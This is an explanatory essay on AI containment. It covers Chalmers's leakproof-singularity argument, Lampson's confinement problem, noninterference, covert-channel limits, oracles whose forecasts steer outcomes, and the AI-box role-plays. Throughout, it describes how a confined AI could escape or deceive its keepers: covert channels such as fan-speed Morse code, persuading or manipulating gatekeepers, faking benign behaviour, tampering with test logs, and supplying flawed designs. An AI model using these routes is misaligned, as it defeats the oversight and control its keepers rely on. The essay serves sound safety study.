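# AI containment: why full isolation is impossible and what simulated worlds can add

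## What it means to confine an AI, wholly or in part

AI containment, also called confinement or "boxing", is the practice of running an artificial intelligence inside an environment that limits its contact with the outside world. The environment may be a computer with no network connection, a program that isolates part of a shared machine, or a simulated world with its own objects and laws. Some proponents hope to keep a dangerous system from doing harm. Others want to study a system whose character they don't yet know before deciding how much access to give it, which requires some information to reach them from inside.

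Complete isolation and limited contact with the outside world are therefore different projects, and an argument that rules out the first may not rule out the second.

### Why an intelligence explosion raises the question

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a successor more capable than itself, the successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises and named its stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", commonly called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human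 is beyond a mouse.

The scale assumes that intelligence is a single thing that an observer can measure and compare between systems. Chalmers granted that someone might deny this assumption, but he adopted it as a simplification. He also measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether such a machine would be conscious.

His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more of their kind, such as a war, a ban or disinclination. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought years were a reasonable guess for the later steps.

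Those intervals make confinement urgent. If AI++ follows AI+ within a few years, the people who build the first AI+ have only that long to learn what it values while they can still act on what they find. Chalmers thought that a powerful system with the wrong values would be disastrous by human standards, even if those values weren't hostile. For example, if a system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, humans have no reason to expect to survive in the long run.

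Chalmers divided the possible precautions into internal and external constraints. Internal constraints concern the structure of the AI itself. Designers might leave out capacities such as autonomy, instil values that suit us, or give the earliest systems a strong aversion to building successors so that the process goes slowly. External constraints, which include containment, concern the AI's relations with us, such as where it runs, what it can affect and whom it can communicate with. Chalmers wanted both kinds, because even designers who have tried to build a benign system will want to check that they succeeded before giving it free access to the world. The need for this check is greater when a system acquires its values through learning or simulated evolution, since its designers then shape those values only indirectly.

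The two kinds of constraint can produce the same outward behaviour. A machine that only answers questions may have no goals of its own, in which case the constraint is internal. Or it may be what the literature calls an oracle, a confined AI that is permitted to output only answers but may have any goals at all. Containment doesn't change the AI's goals, but it gives the keepers (the people who observe the AI and can widen its access) time and a chance to examine it.

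### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists had encountered the problem decades earlier, without AI in mind. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service, on confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer can complain about the wrong results, but if it does the job perfectly while also passing the data to its owner, the customer will usually have no sign of the leak. Lampson's confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

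Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The service could write the data into a file that its owner can read, or remember the data until the owner next calls it. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. If the operating system stops two programs from using a file at the same moment, the service could send a message by opening and closing a file while the owner's program tests whether it is free. The service could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running alongside could read the message from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson noted that this last channel is noisy and possibly very slow, but that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the service has some effect on performance.

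He sorted these routes into storage, which one program writes and another reads; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy gives examples closer to AI. A text terminal that the designers built into the enclosure is a legitimate channel, while a processor fan is a covert one if the AI can send Morse code by changing its speed.

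Lampson assumed that a confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next, and he stated four rules. *Total isolation* means that the program calls no other program. This would be sufficient, but he judged it "quite impractical", because an ordinary program needs the operating system to run, and even an innocent-looking request to it can leak information. He therefore replaced it with *transitivity*, which lets a confined program call others but requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. Under *masking*, the caller determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admitted that letting a customer write his own bill sounds absurd, but purchase orders work this way, since the vendor publishes a price list and the customer computes the charge. *Enforcement* requires the operating system to ensure that the covert channels carry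 only what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk activity to hide the real pattern.

Two of his concessions remain as relevant as the rules. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. And since full enforcement may be expensive, he suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

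Yampolskiy (2012) combined Chalmers's question with Lampson's in *Leakproofing the singularity*, which tried to formalise Chalmers's leakproofing problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, over legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has approved the exchange. He counted an AI as having escaped if it broke those terms.

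In the broad sense, an AI escapes if it sends out even a single unapproved bit, for example in the sound of a fan, although the AI itself has stayed where it was. In the narrower and more usual sense, it escapes when it gains access to the outside world that its keepers did not authorise, for example by reaching a network they had closed to it or copying itself to another machine. Both definitions depend on who does the authorising. If an AI persuades one keeper to connect a cable against the laboratory's rules, the connection has the keeper's approval but not the laboratory's. It makes sense to treat this as an escape, since otherwise the definition would exclude the most obvious way out of confinement.

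Lampson's framework does not apply to AI unchanged. His rules protect the caller from third parties but leave the channel between program and caller open, because only the caller is supposed to get the output. With a confined AI, the caller is the keeper, who is among the people at risk. The requirement of no memory also fits badly, because a system that learns from one day to the next violates it by design. Masking fits worst, because although a caller can work out a bill in advance from a price list, keepers who could work out an AI's answers in advance would have no reason to ask for them.

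### Leakproof isolation as noninterference

Leakproof isolation means that nothing, including information, passes from the AI to the outside world. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a property called noninterference that can make this exact. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see.

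They described a system as an abstract machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a set of internal states. When a user gives a command, the machine moves from one state to another. In each state, each user sees a certain output, for instance a screen display. A history, *w*, is a sequence of pairs, each made up of a user and a command, in the order in which the commands arrived. Write view(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees once the history *w* has run its course from the machine's starting state, and purge(*w*) for the same history with every command of the AI struck out. In this notation the AI does not interfere with the outsiders if

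view(*w*, *u*) = view(purge(*w*), *u*)

for every history *w* and every outsider *u*. In words, outsiders see just what they would have seen if the AI had done nothing.

It follows that outsiders would see the same thing whatever the AI did. Suppose two histories differ only in the AI's commands. Removing those commands from either history leaves the same remainder, and by the definition, the outsiders' view after each history equals their view after that remainder. The two views are therefore identical, so outsiders can't learn anything about what the AI chose.

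A single bit is enough to break this condition. Suppose a lamp in the keepers' office lights up when the AI writes a 1 and stays dark when it writes a 0. The condition fails because the keepers' view depends on the AI's command. If somebody cuts the wire to the lamp, the condition holds. Now suppose the AI shares a processor with a keeper's spreadsheet, and heavy computation by the AI slows the spreadsheet. The condition fails again if the outputs in the model include the time at which each figure appears, but the same machine passes if the modeller left time out.

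Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged this gap. They assumed that their output function contained everything the system gives its users, and added that users could presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. A proof of noninterference is therefore about a model, and covers only the outputs that the model lists. For a real machine, leakproof isolation means noninterference between the AI and everyone and everything outside, with every physical effect of the machine counted as an output, including its heat, noise, power consumption and the time it takes.

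The property applies in only one direction. Even if the AI has no effect on what outsiders see, they may greatly affect what it sees. Swapping the two parties in the condition describes an AI that learns nothing from outside while it runs, but this still doesn't rule out knowledge it had at the start. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the 1982 paper, points out the paper's unstated assumption that the initial state holds nothing sensitive and that information enters only through commands. If an AI was trained on human writing before its makers closed the box, its initial state already contains knowledge of people, which sealing the box doesn't remove.

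The slides also show that the choice of definition matters a great deal when a system involves randomness, since noninterference, the original property, suits mostly deterministic systems. Suppose two users have secrets to keep. One writes a message, the other produces a stream of random bits, and an outsider receives the two combined. The outsider sees only noise, so the message stays hidden. Yet noninterference fails, because without the two users the outsider would see no such noise. The system does satisfy a weaker property, nondeducibility, because every message remains possible whatever the outsider sees. But it would also satisfy nondeducibility if the "random" bits were 0 99% of the time, and the outsider could then guess nearly the whole message. For a confined AI, noninterference is therefore the safer reading of "leakproof". Anyone who claims to have achieved it still has to say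 which version they mean, because Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared a range of formally verified systems and found that their makers had used different specifications, often with small variations that complicated what the proofs implied for security.

### Partial containment as a stated bound

Few working systems could satisfy strict noninterference, even those that involve no AI. A second set of lecture slides, Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability*, gives the example of a password. Ideally, the password would have no effect on anything a stranger can observe. But a login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong guesses, and each response reveals a little about the password. Designers therefore need a way to specify which information may be released and keep the rest in.

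John Rushby (1992) formalized this in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. He drew a policy as a graph whose points are parts of a system and whose arrows are the direct flows of information that the policy permits. His standard example is an encryption device. Unencrypted messages arrive on the "red" side. Their contents pass through an encryption unit, their address headers go around it through a bypass, and the two meet again on the "black" side, which faces the public network. Red affects black, so ordinary noninterference fails. The designers want to guarantee that red affects black only through the encryption unit and the bypass. In the version of noninterference that Rushby adopted from Haigh and Young, an action on the red side may affect the black side only if one of those two components acts in between.

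Most practical proposals for containment roughly match the graph, with a confined AI in place of red, the world in place of black, and a filter and a human reader in place of the components in the middle. Rushby added that saying what the middle components must do is a separate problem. The graph fixes where information may flow, but somebody still has to decide how much may flow and of what kind.

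Partial containment leaves some channels open, but the operators choose, limit and monitor them. A checkable claim of partial containment lists the open channels, gives a limit for each, and states either that nothing passes through any other channel or that leakage stays below a given ceiling. For example, an oracle that displays one yes-or-no answer every hour, exactly on the hour, sends at most 24 bits a day over its permitted channel. The fixed time matters because an AI that could choose the minute of its answer could convey more through the timing than through the answer itself. The more general claim that "the system is in a sandbox" includes no such figures, and it is hard to know what would show it to be false.

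Governments have written bounds of this sort into official criteria. The US Department of Defense (1985) included a guideline on covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* for computers that handle classified material. The Department classed rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. It considered covert channels that could carry less than 1 bit per second at most acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems, where possible, to be able to record the use of any covert channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators could detect a serious leak and act on it.

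| Rate of the covert channel | The Department's view in 1985 | Plain English text in a day, at six characters a word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | above this, "high" | about 180,000 words |
| 1 bit per second | below this, acceptable in most settings | about 1,800 words |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | above this, recording wanted where possible | about 180 words |

The Department accepted slow channels, though it knew they could do harm, because some are built deep into the design of any such computer and because restricting them further often makes the machine worse for its legitimate users. Lampson had offered his customer the same compromise, but without numbers. The Department's numbers suit the problem of stolen files, where the damage grows roughly with the volume and 1,800 words a day is a poor way to steal an archive. But a system that can choose its words can communicate a lot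 in 1,800 of them.

Limiting how much information gets out does not limit the harm it can do. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) gives the example of a woman who publishes her grandmother's maiden name on her blog in one case and her mother's in another. The two cases are the same under noninterference, because in both of them others can detect something she did, and the definition does not cover what they might do with it. But banks have used a mother's maiden name to check identities, and mostly not a grandmother's, so the consequences differ even though the two names contain about the same number of bits.

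### Four things that "containment" covers

People who ask whether an AI is contained may be asking about any of four things. Information may pass from the AI to someone or something outside. Information may also reach the AI, so that it learns about its keepers and their world. The AI may act physically through an effector, a part such as a motor or a network link that lets it change something outside itself. And it may escape. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list similar dangers that a container for AI research should guard against: leakage of information, social engineering (manipulation of the people in charge) and cyberattacks from within the container. An arrangement can restrict one of the four and still allow another, as five cases show.

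| Arrangement | Information out | Information in | Physical action | What escape would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation that nobody looks at | None by design; heat, power use and running time remain | Only what the makers built in | None beyond running the computer | Breaking out through a fault in the software that runs the simulation |
| A simulation whose logs people read afterwards | Yes, with a delay | None during the run | Only through what readers do | The same, or a reader who opens a way out against the rules |
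| An offline machine with a screen and keyboard | Yes, at once | Yes, through whatever the keepers type | Only through what keepers do | A connection that the keepers' rules forbid |
| A public chatbot | Yes, to everyone who uses it | Yes, from everyone who uses it | Only through what users do | Reaching files or machines that the operator closed to it |
| An agent with internet access | Yes, very widely | Yes, very widely | Direct, through any machine that takes its commands | Going beyond the accounts and systems it may use |

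Only a simulation that nobody observes comes close to leakproof isolation. Even then, information could leak through the electricity meter, and it does leak if anyone can see whether the program has stopped. Chalmers thought such an arrangement pointless, because a system that has no effect on us is of no use or interest to us.

Reading the logs later is safer than watching live in one respect, because the AI gets no reaction during the run and so canntry one approach, see it fail and try another. The delay makes no difference to the information that gets out. Rushby's plain-language version of noninterference covers "subsequent outputs", which include a printout read a year later. Information also gets in if the keepers run the simulation more than once, because the changes they make after reading the logs carry some of their reaction into the next run. After a hundred runs, the simulated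 world reflects a good deal about what its makers hoped to find.

An AI could also tamper with the logs of its own tests, a danger that doesn't fit neatly under any of the four headings. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) treats containment chiefly as a condition for testing. On that view, a container has to keep the testers' observations trustworthy as well as keep the system in, so an AI that alters its test records defeats the container's purpose even if it never escapes.

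The offline machine and the chatbot have nearly the same kind of channel. Both exchange text with people, and neither moves anything by itself, leaving aside for now the argument that a screen with a reader in front of it is also an effector. They differ in how many people are at the other end and how much control the operator has over them. A laboratory can choose three careful readers, brief them and have them watch one another. The operator of a public chatbot doesn't choose who uses it. The chatbot is partially contained if its operator has stated limits and enforces them; otherwise it is simply in use.

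The agent with internet access shows why escape is a poor measure of danger. Escape means going beyond what the keepers authorised, so the more they authorise, the fewer actions count as escape. An agent with permission to send messages, spend money and run programs on other machines could do serious damage without breaking any rule of its confinement. A weak system, on the other hand, might escape through a software fault and do nothing of consequence outside. Judging how safe an arrangement is requires assessing all four things separately, and then what the system is able and inclined to do with the openings it has.

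### From the 2009 talk to the 2010 paper

Chalmers first presented his proposal for a "leakproof singularity" on 3 October 2009, at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the prospect of machine superintelligence. He proposed that an intelligence explosion take place entirely inside a simulated world that people had made and could watch. David Wood (2009), who was in the audience, described the plan the next morning in a blog post, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, and noted four maxims: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, swallowing the red pill takes a person out of the simulation, so "no red pills" means that nothing the inhabitants of the simulated world can do leads outside it.

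Wood reports that the talk focused on information coming in, and quotes Chalmers as saying that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". The keepers would observe the simulated minds, but those minds would be unable to perceive the keepers' reactions, since a superintelligence that saw them might learn to manipulate the keepers into letting it out. The plan was therefore not strictly leakproof, because it blocked only information flowing in and let information flow out to the keepers.

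In his paper the following year, Chalmers described the leakproof singularity as an ideal, an environment from which nothing can leak out, but called it "impossible, or at least pointless", because observing the environment at all lets information out. A page later he called it "an unattainable ideal". The paper may differ less from his earlier talk than Wood's post suggests. On 6 October 2009 a reader of the post, Darren Reynolds, commented that Chalmers's own point had been much the same, that a simulation that lets no information out might be possible, with great difficulty, but would be useless. The talk may have included both the proposal and the objection, and Wood, who was writing quickly and with enthusiasm, may have reported mainly the proposal.

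The paper lists seven revised maxims in a footnote, including new ones about building AI from human minds first and giving it values friendly to humans. It keeps the maxims about simulated worlds, going slow and banning red pills. It changes "No external input" to "Minimize input", which is an instruction for partial containment.

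## Why a display screen counts as an effector

Chalmers took only a few sentences to dismiss the leakproof ideal as "impossible, or at least pointless". Set out as numbered premises, Chalmers's argument is this:

1. If a confined AI is to be useful or interesting to us, it must have some effect on us.
2. It can have an effect on us only if we at least observe it.
3. When we observe it, information passes from its environment into ours.
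4. Information that changes what people do changes the world.
5. So no useful AI is leakproof.

The conclusion already follows from the first three premises, because leakproof isolation lets no information out. Premise 4, which Chalmers shortened to the remark that the information "affects us", adds that the escaped information has effects beyond the observer's mind.

The same result also follows from Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. If the keepers see the same thing whatever the AI does, any decision they base on what they see will also be the same, and they could have made it without running the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a physical version in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They say the AI would be safe but useless if its computers were buried under a dozen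 metres of concrete and nobody was allowed near them.

Premise 2 is false as it stands. An AI that balanced the load on a power grid would affect millions of people even if nobody looked at it. But such an AI acts on the world directly, so it is even further from leakproof than one that people merely watch. The premise holds if we amend it slightly to say that an AI can affect us only if it is visible to us or acts on something that affects us. In both cases, the AI is not leakproof.

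### From the screen to the finished device

Motors and network links are clearly effectors, since a system can use them to change things outside itself. A screen seems different because it only emits light. Chalmers used the phrase "physical effectors" for equipment that the keepers might later let the AI use, along with the internet.

Like a screen, a network link does very little by itself. It carries a faint signal, which in a fibre-optic cable is also light, to another machine. That machine has its own power supply and can open a valve or move money. A screen carries light to a person, who can use their hands, make a phone call and perhaps spend a budget. If the link counts as an effector because of what is at the other end, the screen does too.

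Suppose an engineer at a waterworks wants a pump that uses less electricity, and consults an AI on a computer with no network connection. She types in the flow and pressure she needs. The AI designs an impeller, the bladed wheel that drives the water, and the screen shows a drawing of it. The engineer finds the dimensions plausible and copies them by hand into her design software. A workshop cuts the wheel, a fitter installs it, and the pump moves water for the next twenty years.

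If the AI had drawn seven blades instead, the pattern of light on the screen would have been different, and so would the engineer's notes, the file she sent to the workshop and the wheel. The AI's output therefore determines the shape of a piece of metal in another building, as it would if a cable connected the AI to the milling machine.

An AI connected by cable to a milling machine could get a pump made more quickly and reliably than one that shows an engineer a drawing on a screen. The machine carries out any valid command it receives, whereas the engineer may misread the drawing, object to it or decide that the old pump will do. How well she screens designs depends on what she can check. She can measure flow and pressure in an afternoon, but will find it much harder to tell whether the pump's wheel will crack in its ninth year. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes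 an oracle as having "no physical manipulators", but warns that it could still trick people with brilliant technology whose flaws they cannot detect.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice. Its owners hope she will bring back technology no human could have invented. To do so, she will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and she then serves as the AI's arms and legs. Alice needn't be gullible or break any rule, since following the AI's instructions is her job. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people often mistake this argument for a claim about persuasion.

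This argument is convincing for inventions that nobody can check, but less so for answers that are hard to find and easy to test. If an AI works out the combination of a safe, the safe's owner can try it in seconds without understanding how the AI found it. The pump falls between these two cases.

Some definitions already treat answering as a way of acting. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The OECD's definition of an AI system, meant for policymakers, includes content and recommendations among the outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an AI's actions more narrowly, including informing a person, because the person's knowledge changes, but excluding whatever people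 do themselves. On that view, the AI displayed a drawing and the engineer built a pump. This distinction is sensible for deciding who is responsible for the pump, but it is a poor guide to what the keepers should worry about, because the wheel depends on the AI's output whoever is responsible.

A reader can be more or less of an effector. Adam Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures this with a number, ε, for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. If *x* is any state the world might be in after the next step, then

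P(*x*) = (1 − ε) · P(*x* if the person acts alone) + ε · P(*x* if the person does as the message directs).

At ε = 0, the messages have no effect on what happens, which is how Oberman defines a boxed oracle. At ε = 1, the AI in effect acts directly, through a human body. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows it turn by turn along a route she couldn't reconstruct alone.

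In the model, ε rises with use because messages can build reliance. Each message that does so closes a fixed fraction of the gap between ε and 1, while disuse lets ε fall again. If the fraction is 1% and nothing decays, a person who starts out ignoring the AI will follow it more than half the time after 69 such messages. A safety check at deployment would have recorded ε as zero. Oberman also considered an oracle rewarded for its users' approval, where building reliance slightly lowers approval now but raises it later, and asked when this increases the oracle's total reward. With one set of values, it never does in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16.

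The numbers come from a model that Oberman calls a caricature. It leaves out cases where the engineer learns from the drawing without copying it, which she does all the time. For example, she may see why the seven blades would help and design a third wheel of her own. The AI has influenced her design, but ε doesn't measure that influence.

Software guarantees also can't cover what happens after text reaches the screen. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a layer of code around an AI that lets through only certain types of action, and a proof that no other action can pass. If the code matches its specification and the specification leaves nothing out, a more capable AI is no more likely than a weak one to get an unlisted action through. When the only permitted action is displaying text, the proof shows that the AI can do nothing else, but it doesn't cover how the text affects readers.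 The paper leaves truthfulness, deception and persuasion to other methods.

Designers therefore can't list everything that an AI with a screen might bring about, because the list would have to include everything its readers might do. Unintended physical channels also make any list of effectors incomplete. Every running computer disturbs its surroundings in ways unrelated to its purpose, and a part that produces such a disturbance becomes an effector if anything nearby responds. Lampson's doubt about finding every channel applies here too. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), a proposal for keeping many superintelligences in separate enclosures, treats defences against unintended physical channels as an engineering problem outside its scope. It also concedes that more systems mean a greater risk that at least one will escape or otherwise influence the outside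 world undesirably.

### Simulations that nobody watches

One objection to the argument is that an AI can be worth running even if nobody observes it. Chalmers himself gave the best example in his 2012 reply to commentators on his paper. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that we are probably simulated beings, whose creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations in the history of the universe will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might start millions of them at once, leave them running, and gather statistics at the end. He thought such simulations would pose little danger to their makers, because "the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations".

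A simulation can be useful even if nobody watches it run, but it is not leakproof, because the statistics it produces are a channel. Suppose its makers read only the percentage of simulated societies that avoided war. If the inhabitants can change that figure through their actions, what the makers see depends on those actions, and noninterference fails. Reading a printout is also observation, only later and in less detail, so premise 2 still holds.

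The arrangement may still be much safer because of the delay, as with logs read afterwards, and the loss of detail. A percentage can carry little information, especially if it is an average over a million separate worlds, since a change of behaviour in one world then moves it by at most a millionth of its range. This protection is weaker if the worlds contain copies of the same AI, because copies in similar situations are likely to make similar choices, which moves the average as though one AI controlled all of them.

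Chalmers's remark offers human keepers only limited comfort. He was describing superintelligent makers who simulate people like us, and he said only that such makers "may well be able" to devise safeguards against leakage. People who confine a superintelligence would be less capable than the system they were confining.

A simulation from which nobody ever takes even a statistic has no scientific use, but there might be a moral reason to run it. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers considered what keepers should do if they study a simulated AI and decide that its properties are undesirable. He wrote that they may leave it in isolation. Switching it off may be out of the question, because this would be a form of genocide if the simulated systems are conscious, but the keepers could slow the simulation down. An isolated world might then keep running for the sake of its inhabitants. This doesn't refute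 premise 1, which concerns what is useful or interesting to us, but it does mean that "pointless" is too strong for some cases.

### Effects that the AI can steer

Premise 4 doesn't specify what kind of change the information produces, and people react to an AI in many ways that have little to do with its goals. A company's share price may rise on the news that it has built an AI. That effect doesn't depend on what the AI does, so noninterference doesn't cover it. Other effects do depend on the AI's output, although nothing in the AI is aiming at them. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, "without even trying". They also recall that when OpenAI withdrew a model that tended to flatter its users, many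 of them demanded it back. They doubt that the model was trying to win supporters.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that helps separate these effects from the ones an AI steers. A system is an agent, roughly, if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. For a confined AI, the test is whether its output would change if its readers responded differently.

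In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) show how an AI can affect the world without passing this test. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In some rounds nobody saw the forecast, and the network learned only from those rounds. In the others the forecast was public and partly self-fulfilling, because investors and customers reacted to it. The company then made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was going to make 6 and the network forecast 6, the company would make 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

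The network's error went to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones, because publication had changed the companies' profits. The network affected the companies through its forecasts but wasn't steering them, because nothing in its training depended on how the public reacted. It would have forecast 6 however strong the reaction was.

Suppose its designers had instead rewarded it for the accuracy of its public forecasts. A forecast *f* is then exactly right when

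*f* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *f*,

which gives *f* = 10.5. A network that learned to be accurate would announce 10.5, and the company would duly make 10.5. If the public reacted half as strongly, so that 0.3 replaced 0.6, the accurate forecast would be 6. This network's output does depend on how its readers respond, so it passes the test, although nobody gave it any goal concerning the companies. It acquired a kind of steering simply because its designers scored it on a world that its answers had already changed.

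The distinction matters for safety but not for whether a system is leakproof, since both networks send information out and change the profits. An unsteered effect can do serious harm, but it is like an ordinary accident, and keepers who notice it can change their own behaviour and expect the AI's output to stay the same. A steered effect adjusts to such changes, so if the keepers become more sceptical, the AI's answers may change to suit sceptical readers.

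### What the argument leaves unproved

The premises hold up well, with one repair, but they prove less than they may seem to. A pocket calculator is useful and affects people only when someone looks at its display, and the figures it shows have changed what engineers build. Chalmers's reasoning correctly implies that a calculator isn't leakproof, but that is no reason for alarm.

Part of the confusion comes from Chalmers using the word "leak" in two senses. He meant that the AI systems themselves might get out when he compared the leakproof world with *The Matrix*, but that information would get out when he showed that the ideal was unattainable. His argument is valid because the ideal excluded both kinds of leak. But he showed only that information gets out, and readers can easily think he showed that the AI will get out too.

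The argument that the leak could lead to an escape also assumes that the AI can predict how its readers will respond to different outputs, and that it will exploit this to obtain access its keepers didn't mean to give. For this to be true, some output must be able to persuade people to give that access, and the AI must be able to find that output and have a reason to use it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built all of this into a simple model of an oracle. The oracle chooses one output from a list, at least one output on the list eventually leads to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle will therefore choose an output that frees it. They describe these assumptions as deliberately pessimistic, since a design that is safe under them should also be safe in easier cases. This makes the model useful for testing designs, but it isn't evidence that any output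 would lead real keepers to release an oracle.

The argument depends largely on the AI's ability to choose effective outputs. Suppose that one output in ten million would persuade the keepers to connect the machine to a network. An AI that chose at random would have a one-in-ten-million chance with each answer, while one that could predict the keepers' responses might succeed on the first attempt. It might not need an explicit model of human psychology, because training that rewards whatever readers approve of can find effective outputs by trial and error.

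Chalmers went on to supply the missing premise. He noted that the AI's keepers would presumably have some way to give it greater access, so its release would depend on human decisions. He then argued that an AI++ could reverse engineer human psychology and work out which messages would lead them to grant that access. His case that a superintelligence would escape therefore rests on how well it understands people. The observation argument doesn't address this, and because it applies equally to a calculator and an AI++, it can't explain why the AI++ is the dangerous one.

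*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to catastrophe into stages, including real effects in the world, their spread on a large scale and the failure of attempts to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one stage doesn't automatically support the others. A screen with a reader makes real effects possible, but a faulty pump at one waterworks wouldn't show that the harm could spread widely or that nobody could stop it.

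An AI can cause harm without escaping. Suppose it gives an engineer a design for a wheel that will crack in its ninth year. The AI is still on its offline machine, and nobody has broken a rule. It only has to predict which faults her tests will miss, not whether she can resist a plea for freedom.

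## Whether a confined AI could persuade its keepers

Chalmers's case for escape rests on three disputed claims: the keepers can give the AI greater access, some output would lead them to do so, and the AI can find that output. He argued only about what would happen if the AI wanted to get out, and left open whether it would want to.

### Faster thinking and better models of people

An early version of the argument relies on speed. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. In reply, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the readers, over some years of their own time, would come up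 with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, an AI has eleven and a half days to think for every second of its keepers' time, and three years while one of them reads a screen of text for a minute and a half. But thinking faster doesn't give it more evidence about them. If a keeper types one sentence a minute, the AI has seen sixty sentences after an hour, just as a slow AI would have. The extra time helps most if the AI already knows a lot about people. Vinge doubted that speed was what mattered most. He called a mind that was merely faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

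Vinge's prisoner can escape without persuading anyone to release it. The masters follow its advice for their own reasons, as the engineer did with the pump, and the release is a side effect. A keeper's firm resolve never to release the AI does not protect against this.

Chalmers argued instead that the keepers would decide to release the AI. Even an AI+ could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save with access to the world. He thought an AI++ could win its release even without conversation if it had read human texts, because it could choose its behaviour with its observers in mind. For example, the inhabitants of a simulated world might develop most of a cure for a disease that also kills people outside, leaving a last step that needs a real laboratory.

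Chalmers noted that an AI with no human texts might still find hints about its designers in the design of its world, or act on the mere possibility that it has designers. The argument is weaker in this case, because an AI that only suspects it is being watched has little idea what its watchers want.

Understanding people perfectly also doesn't guarantee that there is a message that would persuade them. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child will draw, because no winning move exists. But Chalmers's plan probably does give the AI a way to persuade its keepers. They study it in order to release it if its behaviour convinces them that it is benign, so a dangerous AI needs only to imitate that behaviour.

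### The AI-box role-plays

The only evidence Chalmers cited for the power of persuasion was a set of role-plays that Yudkowsky devised in 2002 to answer people who said they could always just refuse to let an AI out. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other for at least two hours. Under Yudkowsky's published rules, the gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie but can't offer the gatekeeper any real-world reward, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count, so the game excludes the route that Vinge described.

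In March 2002 Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell, and would have paid him $10 for holding out. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours, as Yudkowsky told a mailing list that month. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after the second game, but said he had followed the AI's side of them in both. He later played three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

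Others took up the game. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him. According to that page, the two men won on "many - but not all" occasions. Another player reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in. But a commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* claimed never to have lost as gatekeeper, "Because I play to win". A second commenter planned to give the same refusal to every offer and be bored for two hours.

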